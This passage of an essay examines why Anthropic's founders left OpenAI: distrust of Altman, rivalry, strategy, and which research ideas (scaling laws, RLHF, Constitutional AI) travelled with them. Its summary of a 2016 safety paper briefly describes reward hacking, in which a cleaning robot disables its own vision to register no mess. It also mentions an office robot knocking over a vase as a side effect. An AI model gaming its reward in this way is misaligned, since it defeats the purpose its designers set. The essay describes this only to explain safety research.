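Towards the end of 2020, as a group formed around Amodei to start a new company, Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported to the board instead of Altman and did not have to work with Brockman.

Sutskever has described bigger demands. He gave sworn testimony in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces much of it. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's independent directors, he had complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When a lawyer asked him about the memo, Sutskever said he felt these conditions were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

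He also admitted that he didn't know the conditions precisely. Nobody in the exchange gives a date, so the memo may be about an earlier negotiation than the one at Amodei's house. Sutskever and Amodei had set OpenAI's research direction together, so Sutskever would have lost his share of that role if Amodei had taken over all of research. When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had tried to remove Altman in 2023, so he wasn't protecting him.

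The two versions are fairly close on Brockman. If Amodei had stayed and refused to work with him, OpenAI would have had to dismiss Brockman or keep the two men apart, and they had already been unable to share a project. The versions differ more on what else Amodei wanted. In one, he wanted to run all research, which meant taking over areas that other people ran. In the other, he wanted to report to the board, mainly to get out from under Altman.

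That was still a lot to ask. A chief executive normally decides what a vice president works on and can fire him. Under Amodei's condition, Altman would have lost that authority, and part-time directors would have had to settle disputes between two executives. Companies often let their head of internal audit report directly to the board so that the chief executive can't suppress bad findings, but an auditor inspects work that other people manage. Amodei would have gone on managing the research himself. Altman could reasonably have thought this would leave OpenAI with two bosses.

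### Distrust outside Amodei's group

Others at OpenAI later came to distrust Altman too, which makes the distrust felt by Anthropic's founders harder to dismiss as a grudge. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever's 2023 memo described "a consistent pattern of lying" and executives set against one another, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors who tried to oust Altman that year, testified about his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports similar testimony from Mira Murati, whose promotion OpenAI had announced together with Amodei's departure.

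These three witnesses are not fully independent. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people involved. Toner was one of the directors who received the memo. Sutskever also said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he later regretted his part in the attempt to remove Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury in the trial sided with Altman and OpenAI, but it was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict is little evidence of whether Altman was honest with Amodei.

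Distrust of Altman did not by itself send people to Anthropic. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before November 2023, yet he thought Amodei's conditions were unfair, and when he left OpenAI in 2024 he founded his own company. He dated his doubts about Altman only to about 2022, so it's unclear whether he shared Amodei's view of Altman when Amodei left.

### How the founders' public explanation changed

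The founders took years to mention trust in public. In the December 2020 farewell that OpenAI quoted, Dario Amodei thanked Altman and told everyone in the field "to work together to make sure things go well". *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of notes on the company, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. But in March 2022 Daniela Amodei still said that the founders "really just wanted the opportunity" to do focused research together.

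In July 2025 Dario Amodei told the Big Technology podcast that safety efforts succeed only under trustworthy, sincere leaders, and that anyone working for a dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He went further in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, covered by Mint, asking why anyone would argue with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He didn't name Altman in either interview, but he was explaining why he had left OpenAI.

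His private view was much older. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," a line that Farrow and Marantz published and thezvi quotes. He probably wrote it while he still worked there. If so, he already distrusted Altman when he thanked him in front of the staff, and the change in the public explanation was mostly a change in what he was willing to say.

He had good reasons to wait. In December 2020 the group was still leaving. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, lists LinkedIn profiles that put three of the departures in December, January and February. Daniela was leading the exit negotiations through lawyers, and any non-disparagement agreement would have restrained the founders further. They also had to find investors. OpenAI had just begun selling its first product and had good reason to present the departure as amicable. In 2022 Anthropic needed researchers,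 and a focused research programme would attract them better than a public feud.

By 2026 Amodei stood to gain from talking about trust. Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and trying to go public first, and Hagey and Jin report that its staff called their brand strategy the "healthy alternative". In a Slack post, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". That April, Altman complained on a podcast that "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI doesn't help". He had a personal reason to object, because somebody had attacked his home days after the New Yorker article appeared. But he also had a reputation to protect as a chief executive, and it suited him to discuss his critics' tone rather than their charges.

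The friendly statements of 2020 and the hostile ones of 2026 therefore both served the interests of the people who made them. That doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the notes and the November 2019 email, neither of which was written for customers.

### What each explanation predicts

Strategy, distrust of particular leaders, and rivalry for control can each explain the split. All three surely played a part, but each explanation leads us to expect somewhat different things.

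| What happened | Strategy | Distrust of leaders | Rivalry for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole group left | Likely, if the group agreed on strategy | Likely, if the others had seen the same conduct | Less likely, unless the others followed out of loyalty |
| They built a competitor | Likely only if no existing lab had the right strategy | Possible, but joining a trusted leader would also do | Likely |
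| Amodei asked to report to the board | Not an obvious request, since it leaves the strategy as it was | Likely, since it removes Altman from the chain of command | Likely, since it removes a superior |

A feud between Dario Amodei and Brockman could explain why Amodei left, but Clark and Olah had no need to give up good jobs over it. Loyalty may still have played a large part in their leaving. The Amodeis had managed the other founders, and Dario's circle was distinct enough that OpenAI's staff called it "the pandas". People who like their manager often follow him without weighing every argument he has had with his own boss. But not everyone who left that winter followed Amodei. The forum thread mentions Jacob Jackson, who left for a project of his own.

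Distrust alone doesn't explain why they founded a company. In the Bloomberg interview Amodei described Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as someone he had known for 15 years and could work with, and he said that there were people outside Anthropic whom he trusted. If he felt the same way in 2020, he could have left Altman for a leader he trusted at a lab that was already building powerful models. He had considered DeepMind the year before. That he started a company instead suggests that he wanted to be in charge, or that he disagreed with DeepMind's strategy as well, or both. (Anthropic now buys computing power from Google, DeepMind's owner, so his praise in 2026 may be a little warmer than his opinion in 2020.)

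Amodei's demand to report to the board fits distrust and rivalry about equally well. But he also asked for a safety veto over releases, which makes most sense if he cared about strategy. If Sutskever's version of the conditions is right and Amodei wanted to run all of research, rivalry becomes much more plausible.

Merger talks in November 2023 offer a rough test of these motives. In the days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, the board and Anthropic discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that both Amodeis joined a call about the proposal, and that Anthropic expressed excitement but also concern about practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that such a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

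Less than three years after the split, with Altman gone, the founders were willing to consider returning to OpenAI. If they had thought its strategy was beyond repair, they would probably have shown less interest. But they would have returned as its leaders, free to change the strategy, and the offer would have appealed as much to someone who wanted control as to someone who merely distrusted Altman. Sutskever, who opposed the proposed merger, didn't know which side had approached the other.

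### When distrust is a view about safety

So far I have treated distrust and strategy as separate, which is a little artificial. A lab's safety policy consists largely of promises about what it will do later, when it is under pressure to break them, so the policy's value depends on who will be making the decisions.

Suppose two researchers agree that a certain safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, provided the chief executive sticks to it. One thinks there is a 90% chance he will, so she expects the risk to fall to 1.1%. The other puts the chance at 20% and expects the risk to fall only to 1.8%. They agree on strategy, but the second has much less reason to stay and negotiate for the safeguard.

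Something like this seems to have happened to Amodei. In 2019 Altman accepted Amodei's most important safety demand, and the contract with Microsoft then undercut it. After that, even complete agreement from Altman might not have reassured him. Sutskever reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that Altman's conduct did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

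This argument can be used to present any grudge as a matter of principle. If a leader's character matters to the fate of humanity, even his failure to invite a colleague to meet Obama can be made to seem important. One useful test is whether an incident would have worried a safety researcher who had no personal stake in it. The merger provision and a hidden list of GPT-3 customers would have. The conflicting promises of 2018 are a borderline case, since they concerned jobs but also showed how far Altman could be trusted. The podcast and the publicity clause would have worried only Amodei.

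The argument also applies to Anthropic. Its staff have to rely on Amodei's word much as he once had to on Altman's, and his use of Radford's preferences in a staff meeting reflects badly on him. Sutskever doubts that any lab can solve the problem by finding a better person. In his deposition he predicted that whoever is in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among such people will resemble choosing among politicians. If he is right, changing the leader will improve safety less than Amodei hopes, and rules that bind the leader will improve it more.

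I think distrust of Altman did the most to end the relationship, disputes over strategy gave Amodei his best reasons for leaving, and rivalry with Brockman made a compromise much harder. This makes the split weaker evidence against employer influence, because someone can distrust a lab's chief executive and still share the lab's understanding of AGI. That understanding may even have led the founders to leave. If whoever builds AGI first will hold enormous power, the character of the person in charge matters a great deal, and it makes sense to start a rival to someone you distrust. Altman had reasoned about Google in much the same way in 2015.

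## Which of OpenAI's ideas did the leavers take with them?

龙 reports that the terms of their exit let Anthropic's founders take some of OpenAI's internal research documents with them. They would have kept most of the ideas anyway, since they had published many of them. Their publications can be used to trace particular ideas from before they joined OpenAI, through their years there, to Anthropic. OpenAI can claim little credit for ideas they already held when they arrived or brought into the company themselves.

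### Safety research before OpenAI

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed AI systems. Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, and only one of the six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI. They illustrated the problems with a robot that cleans offices:

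- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it can't ask the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
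- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

So at least two of the founders, Amodei and Olah, didn't need OpenAI to interest them in AI safety. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is much milder than what Anthropic later published. It says that AI will probably be overwhelmingly beneficial, and that talk of superintelligent machines can make the discussion needlessly speculative. It calls for work on problems that researchers can test now and that matter for cutting-edge systems. It doesn't claim that safety researchers should build those systems themselves, or that careful labs must get ahead of careless ones. Perhaps Amodei and Olah didn't believe this yet, or perhaps they thought a paper for machine-learning researchers was the wrong place to argue it.

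Amodei may have drawn his willingness to build something he fears from history books. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), Roose traces it to Amodei's scientific hero, the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard discovered the nuclear chain reaction that made the atomic bomb possible and tried to keep it secret. When that failed, he urged the American government to build the bomb before the Nazis could. Roose thinks Amodei's view is sincere and not recent, but he doesn't say when Amodei came to it. Anyone who admired Szilard would have found OpenAI's charter easy to agree with. Szilard is an awkward model for a lab, though, because he had no control over the weapon once it existed, and his 1945 petition to restrain its use against Japan failed.

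### Scaling

In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His claim was that clever new techniques matter far less than a few basic ingredients, of which he listed seven: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that goes on working as the model grows, and two that keep the calculations numerically stable. He told Patel that he still believes it. (He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the date or the memory is slightly off.)

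Dario Amodei's belief in scale partly predated his job at OpenAI. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he first noticed bigger models doing better while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, before OpenAI existed.

The focus on language models is the clearest example of something the founders learned at OpenAI, and Anthropic's entire business depends on it. 龙 credits the memo with turning OpenAI towards large language models, but Amodei told Patel that it wasn't about language models in particular. At the time, robotics and game-playing looked like equally serious routes to AGI. Alec Radford built GPT-1, and Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that many people at OpenAI doubted language would lead anywhere until they saw GPT-2. Amodei had a safety reason to be interested, because he wanted a model that people could talk to about human values and correct. After GPT-2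 he came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. The founders therefore learned this from a colleague's experiments, which is different from adopting management's views.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November. Clark and Amanda Askell, who both later went to Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's report on this staged release. Anthropic handled its own first model similarly. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's essay on its strategy, the company had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It began deploying the model only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

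In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and six colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which turned Amodei's hunch into a formula. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next word, and found that it falls smoothly as the model's size, data and computing power grow. If data and computing power are plentiful, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model. Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84. These gains are modest for the money, but a lab can predict them before it pays to train the model, which makes a very large model easier to justify to an investor.

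Four of Anthropic's seven founders wrote that paper. They became surer of scaling while they worked at OpenAI, but largely because of results they had produced themselves. Amodei told Patel that in 2019 he put the odds on scaling at about 50%. He now sees a 90% chance of AI reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Anthropic says that in 2019 logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities looked like possible "walls", and argues that some have since fallen.

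An outsider would struggle to tell whether a researcher was persuaded by experiments or by colleagues, and the researcher might struggle too. In the same essay, Anthropic admits that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", which is close to what the convergence claim predicts.

### Learning from human judgements

RLHF grew out of the problem of scalable oversight. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without showing them a score. Their method runs in a loop:

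1. The program acts, and the system selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person picks the better clip in each pair, which takes three to five seconds.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give each clip a number that fits the person's choices.
4. The program trains to earn high predicted rewards, which produces new clips to judge.

If the predictor gives clip A a total of a and clip B a total of b, the predicted probability that people prefer A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), or about 73% for totals of 2 and 1. If people choose A less often than this, training moves the two totals closer together. The researchers used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

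Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 paper, which described the oversight problem, and the 2017 paper, which offered a partial solution. OpenAI paid for some of the work on the 2017 paper, but three of its six authors were at DeepMind. Amodei's website calls him "the co-inventor" of RLHF, but in 2017 he, Christiano and their colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had already used the basic approach and that their main contribution was scaling it up to modern deep learning. In 2019 Brown and Amodei joined an OpenAI project that applied the method to GPT-2, in which people judged text rather than a simulated robot's backflips.

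### The paired papers of 2022

In December 2021 Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and compared simple ways of making large language models behave that way. Placing sample conversations before the user's question improved the model's behaviour. Models that learned from people's rankings of answers did considerably better than models that imitated good answers.

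A few months later, the two labs published papers on full RLHF assistants less than six weeks apart. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's paper was *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

| | OpenAI, March 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
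| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Starting point | A model that imitates answers written by contractors | A model that has absorbed a set of sample conversations |
| Human judgement | Contractors rank several answers to a request, often one from an API customer | Workers chat with the model and choose the better of two replies |
| Harmful requests | Contractors put helpfulness first during training | Workers try to provoke harmful replies, which go into a separate data set |
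| Main finding | People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger | Large models gained helpfulness without losing other abilities, but helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted |

Both labs then followed the 2017 method. Askell had worked on InstructGPT before she left OpenAI, and her name is on both papers. The leavers also continued to influence their old employer. Fifteen months after the split, OpenAI took the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" from her 2021 paper to describe what it wanted from a model.

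Anthropic collected separate data on harmlessness, which suggests a somewhat different priority, but colleagues in the same department could easily have disagreed that much. The labs differed more in what they did with the results. OpenAI had already made InstructGPT the default for its API customers by the time it published the paper, while Anthropic was giving few outsiders access to Claude.

### Constitutional AI

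Anthropic made a larger change in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. In RLHF, people decide which answers are harmful. In Constitutional AI, people write a short list of principles, and a model applies them:

1. The model answers a harmful request, such as one for help in breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It reads one of the principles, criticises its own answer and rewrites it.
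3. Researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model looks at pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. Researchers train a reward predictor on these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and then continue as in RLHF.

Anyone can read and criticise a list of principles, whereas it's hard to work out what values a model has learned from tens of thousands of workers' choices. Using one also means fewer people have to spend their days reading vile text. But a model that fails to detect a subtle harm in its own answer may fail again when it evaluates that answer, and somebody at Anthropic still has to choose the principles.

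Constitutional AI keeps most of RLHF but replaces human judges with a model. Because a model can check far more answers than people can, it is also another attempt at the oversight problem of 2016. The founders' most distinctive method at Anthropic therefore grew out of one they had developed at OpenAI, which itself grew out of a question two of them had asked at Google. Yet Anthropic lists Constitutional AI among the early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, a trend it expects to make the arrival of powerful AI harder to manage.

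### Why Anthropic says safety research needs frontier models

OpenAI's charter says the company must be on the cutting edge because advocacy alone would give it too little influence over AGI. Anthropic comes to nearly the same conclusion in *Core views on AI safety*, but it argues from how science works:

1. AI may transform the world soon, perhaps within a decade, and nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave reliably well.
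2. Safety researchers make rapid progress only if they can experiment on the thing they are studying.
3. Small models are poor substitutes for large ones. Some dangers may appear only near human level, some methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how both change with scale.
4. Safety research therefore needs an organisation that works with frontier models and puts safety first.
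5. The value of this research is greater than the harm the organisation does by speeding up development.

Anthropic focuses mostly on the first three steps of the argument. It doesn't state the fifth outright, though the conclusion depends on it. It concedes that safety-motivated work could accelerate dangerous technology, says that excessive caution would leave careful researchers too far behind, and calls the choice a balancing act. It doesn't estimate how large either effect is.

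The fourth step also has a gap, because researchers who need to use a frontier model don't necessarily need to train one. They could work at an existing lab, as the founders had, or negotiate access from outside. Anthropic says in the essay that safety work also requires an organisation that knows how to put new research into real systems quickly. It could add that the founders had already tried doing safety research inside a lab whose leaders they came to distrust. This second reply is better, but it makes the case for Anthropic depend on a case against OpenAI that the essay doesn't make.

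Matuschak criticised the essay within a month of its publication. He pointed out that it doesn't discuss anybody's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. It also doesn't explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. He quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, who thought that the plan relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, Habryka wrote, supporting Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

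Matuschak goes too far when he says the essay ignores deliberate misuse, because Anthropic names it as one of the main risks if safety turns out to be easy. His point about incentives is much harder to answer. The fifth step is a judgement about whether Anthropic's existence does more good than harm, and Anthropic's own employees are making that judgement. The company did say it would make public commitments about when it would develop more capable models and let an outside organisation evaluate them, but at that stage both were still plans.

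Anthropic also posted the essay on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A reader there asked whether Anthropic would stop if OpenAI and DeepMind shut down or agreed to slow down. The answer depends on which version of the third step Anthropic relies on, and the essay supports both. If its researchers need the best models that currently exist, they can stop when everyone else does, but if they need models near human level, they have a reason to keep building alone.

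Anthropic has no equivalent of the merge-and-assist clause either, although that was the part of the charter Amodei had cared about most. It says instead that if safety proves unsolvable, it will "sound the alarm" and help redirect the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. That promise depends on evidence about AI, whereas OpenAI had promised to respond to a rival's progress.

### Who influenced whom

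OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that a careful lab has to work at the frontier. Amodei had helped write OpenAI's charter and had then pushed OpenAI further in the same direction, so Anthropic's founders may not have absorbed this idea from their employer.

Hao describes how this happened with GPT-3. Amodei told his colleagues that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed. Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest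 bet possible. In this case, an employee changed his employer's strategy. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 and came to share its faith in scale would have been adopting Amodei's view, even though Amodei had already left.

Research on other industries suggests that founders generally take a good deal from their old employers. The sociologist Damon Phillips (2002) studied fifty years of Silicon Valley law firms and argued that lawyers who leave to found a firm transfer resources and routines from their old one. This made the new firm more likely to survive and the old one more likely to fail, especially when the founder had been more senior. Phillips measured firms' survival rather than their founders' beliefs, so his results offer only loose support here. But they fit Anthropic's founding, in which a vice president of research left with the people who had built OpenAI's main product.

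Some of the shared ideas probably came from neither company. *Gods and Demons* describes many of OpenAI's safety researchers as early followers of effective altruism. The movement's forums encouraged people to take jobs at the leading labs. They also helped spread terms such as "AI timelines" (estimates of when AI will reach AGI and other milestones) and "hardware overhang", which appeared in OpenAI's 2021 research plan. When employees of two labs have read the same forum posts, their agreement is weak evidence that either lab shaped their views.

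### The charge of accelerating AI

Some critics in the AI safety community call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". They argue that the group scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3 faster than colleagues wanted, published results that showed competitors how to follow, and then founded another competitor. Each time, the founders gave safety as a reason for something that brought powerful AI closer. According to 龙, people at OpenAI similarly call the Amodeis hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up the race. OpenAI is in that race too, but its staff could still be right.

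Hao's reporting partly supports the charge. GPT-3 renewed interest in large language models among researchers at Google and Meta, and it led DeepMind to put more resources into the models. But the heads of Google and Meta didn't fully commit to them until after ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched nearly two years after Amodei had left. His group probably hastened the race by supplying the scaling laws, GPT-3 and much of RLHF, but OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT set off the rush.

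The group and its allies gave several defences of scaling language models. One was that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. The critics reply that nobody else was spending comparable sums, which fits Hao's account. Another was the risk of a hardware overhang. If labs stop scaling while chips keep getting cheaper, the first lab to resume can make a huge and sudden jump, which leaves society less time to adapt. Christiano has said that in hindsight this effect seems real. The critics answer that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more, so scaling early may not reduce the overhang much.

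The main defence was that safety work needed capable models, and RLHF is the best example. Anthropic argues that RLHF was safety research because Constitutional AI and automated searches for harmful behaviour would have been impossible without it. It adds that companies have a reason to invest in safety methods if those methods make models more valuable. Critics of RLHF object that making models more valuable also attracts money to building models.

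The founders made a good trade if the group's work brought AGI forward by two years but gave safety researchers five years' worth of progress, and a bad one if those numbers were reversed. Neither side can reliably measure these numbers, and the founders had a professional and later a financial interest in believing the trade was good.

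## What does the exit show about the limits of an employer's influence?

Most employees who disagree with their company argue for a while, lose, and stay, and after a few years some forget why they objected. Amodei's group argued for three years and then left. How much we can learn from their exit about employers in general depends on what made it possible, because most safety researchers have few of the group's advantages.

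### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to a firm, organisation or country that is getting worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means speaking up and trying to put things right. Loyalty affects the choice, since someone who is attached to an organisation will usually try to improve it for longer before leaving.

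Amodei's group first pressed for change from inside OpenAI, and that kind of pressure is stronger when the people applying it might leave. In Farrow and Marantz's account, OpenAI dropped the countries plan after employees talked about quitting. By 2020 the group had prepared the same threat far more thoroughly. During the final negotiations the seven founders shared a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", 龙 reports. The name is short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what you will do if the talks fail, and a good alternative lets you ask for more. According to 量子位, the founders used the channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

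This time the threat to leave didn't work, or perhaps it was no longer a threat. The staff had already discussed names for their new company, so they may not have much wanted OpenAI to give in.

Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most about a bad school move their children elsewhere, the school loses the people most likely to complain. Something similar probably happened at OpenAI, which lost the vice president who wanted a safety veto and the policy director who had kept GPT-3 from Kanye West. The safety researchers who stayed had fewer allies in senior roles. If they argued less in 2021 than in 2020, they may simply have had less hope of winning.

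Hirschman wrote that Americans who had left Europe soon "couldn't care less" about the communities they came from, and he contrasted them with émigrés, who go on fighting from abroad. Anthropic's founders resemble the émigrés, and their beliefs left them little choice. Unlike an engineer who quits a badly run car company, a researcher who thinks OpenAI might build a dangerous AGI is still exposed to the company's mistakes after resigning. This gives safety researchers a reason to stay at a lab they distrust, where they can at least try to influence it. Many who stay may be doing so for that reason, so staying is poor evidence that they have adopted the lab's views.

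### Who could afford to leave

OpenAI's headcount in December 2020 is uncertain. It had 60 employees in 2017, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation in To Vima. A commonly quoted figure for 2020 is about 120, but the company was growing and the true number may have been higher. If it had between 120 and 200 employees, the dozen who left were 6 to 10% of the staff.

The group that left for Anthropic made up a much larger share of the people who mattered most to OpenAI's research than of its staff as a whole. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", has 31 authors. Eight of them, about a quarter, were in that group, including the first author, Brown, and the last, Amodei. The other 23 did not leave with them.

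Seniority made it easier to leave. Investors will listen to someone who has run research at a leading lab, and so will the colleagues that person wants to hire. A junior researcher with the same objections could also have resigned, but would have had to find another employer, and hardly anybody would have noticed.

The leavers also had each other. In 2020 the Amodeis built up an inner circle with private Slack channels, where people used safety jargon that less technical colleagues couldn't follow, according to 龙. 量子位 adds that the members saw themselves as the people who took AI risk most seriously, while other colleagues increasingly saw a clique that ran itself. Part of this circle was domestic. Daniela Amodei and her husband, Karnofsky, talked through management problems with a panel of stuffed animals, each with its own role. (Jinji, a lazy cat, recommended cancelling meetings.)

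People find it easier to dissent when someone else does too, and Amodei's colleagues could disagree with Altman without being alone. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in a group give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about a third of the time. They did so far less often when even one other person gave the right answer. Asch's participants were judging the length of lines, where the right answer was plain to see, so the effect may be different when people argue about the risks of AGI.

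This circle makes the exit weaker evidence of independent thought. Its members resisted OpenAI's influence partly because they belonged to a group with its own influence on them. Someone who spent all day in Amodei's private channels might have left OpenAI to conform with the others there.

### Effective altruism and its money

The circle had ties to a larger community outside the company. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell partnered with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of effective altruism and AI safety research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

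These ties gave safety researchers people to impress other than their managers. A researcher's friends and possible future funders might think she was being brave even if OpenAI's leaders found her obstructive. An employer has less influence over someone who can get respect and a salary elsewhere.

Hao gives a much harsher account of this community in *Gods and Demons*. She describes effective altruists in Silicon Valley as largely working, living and dating among themselves, and says newcomers quickly absorbed a whole set of dogmas. This is a sweeping description of a movement, not of Anthropic's founders in particular. But if she is even partly right, some safety researchers were harder for OpenAI to persuade because their friends had already shaped their views.

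Ties to the effective altruism community did not determine who took which side, however. Brockman also became interested in some of its ideas, through Karnofsky, but he stayed at OpenAI as Amodei's main opponent.

By Hao's figures, funding for AI safety research linked to the movement rose above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half as much a year over the previous seven years. She attributes much of this to Open Philanthropy and to the FTX Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Funding grew partly because the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 convinced more people that the danger was urgent. Amodei's group had therefore helped create the alarm that made a safety-focused company easier to fund.

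Most of this money arrived after the group had resigned, so it can't fully explain the decision. But the founders knew some of the likely investors. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round, and in April 2022 Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million. A group with the same objections to OpenAI but no rich acquaintances who shared them might have stayed and kept objecting.

### DeepMind, or a company of their own

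In 2019, when Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, Kaplan asked why they didn't start a company instead. According to 量子位, Kaplan argued that Amodei wouldn't be at ease at any existing lab, while 龙 writes that Kaplan proposed taking along everyone who cared about safety.

If Amodei had gone to DeepMind by himself, he would have lost his team and become one senior researcher among many. The people he left behind would have had to choose between staying at OpenAI without him and looking for work elsewhere. A new company would let them stay together, and each person who agreed to come made joining less risky for the next.

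Kaplan was also the founder who depended least on OpenAI, since he was only a consultant there and had a university post. This may be a coincidence, but it's easier to suggest leaving when you already have another job.

### The terms of the "divorce"

The founders called the exit negotiations "The Divorce". 龙 and 量子位 relay these terms from Roose's essay:

- For a few weeks, the leavers could recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted.
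- For a year after that, Anthropic would not actively recruit from OpenAI.
- The leavers could take some internal research documents.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

OpenAI agreed to let a future rival recruit its staff for a few weeks, in return for a year without further recruiting and a promise of silence. It couldn't have stopped people from following Amodei anyway, because California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable.

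The recruiting terms make it harder to estimate how many employees agreed with Amodei. Someone he wanted could move fairly easily during the hiring window, but an engineer who decided to leave the following summer would have had to approach Anthropic herself. The founders also planned a lab of only about 50 people, with very high "talent density", so plenty of sympathisers would never have received an offer. The number who left is therefore only a minimum for the number who agreed, although a few may have joined mainly for the job.

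The non-disparagement agreement also helps explain why the founders were polite in public for years. Neither 龙 nor 量子位 mentions how long it lasted. Amodei's harshest words about OpenAI, including "evil", come from internal messages at Anthropic.

The group announced its departure at a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. Colleagues filled the chat with shocked emojis and wondered who would train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all", and then the founders' screens went black because OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. Most companies would do the same to people who had just announced a rival lab. A few hours later the founders held their first meeting by video. They had no chips, no data and no settled name, since somebody already owned the web address for the one they wanted, Sparrow Systems. They drank a toast, and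 龙 writes that they laughed more than they had in months.

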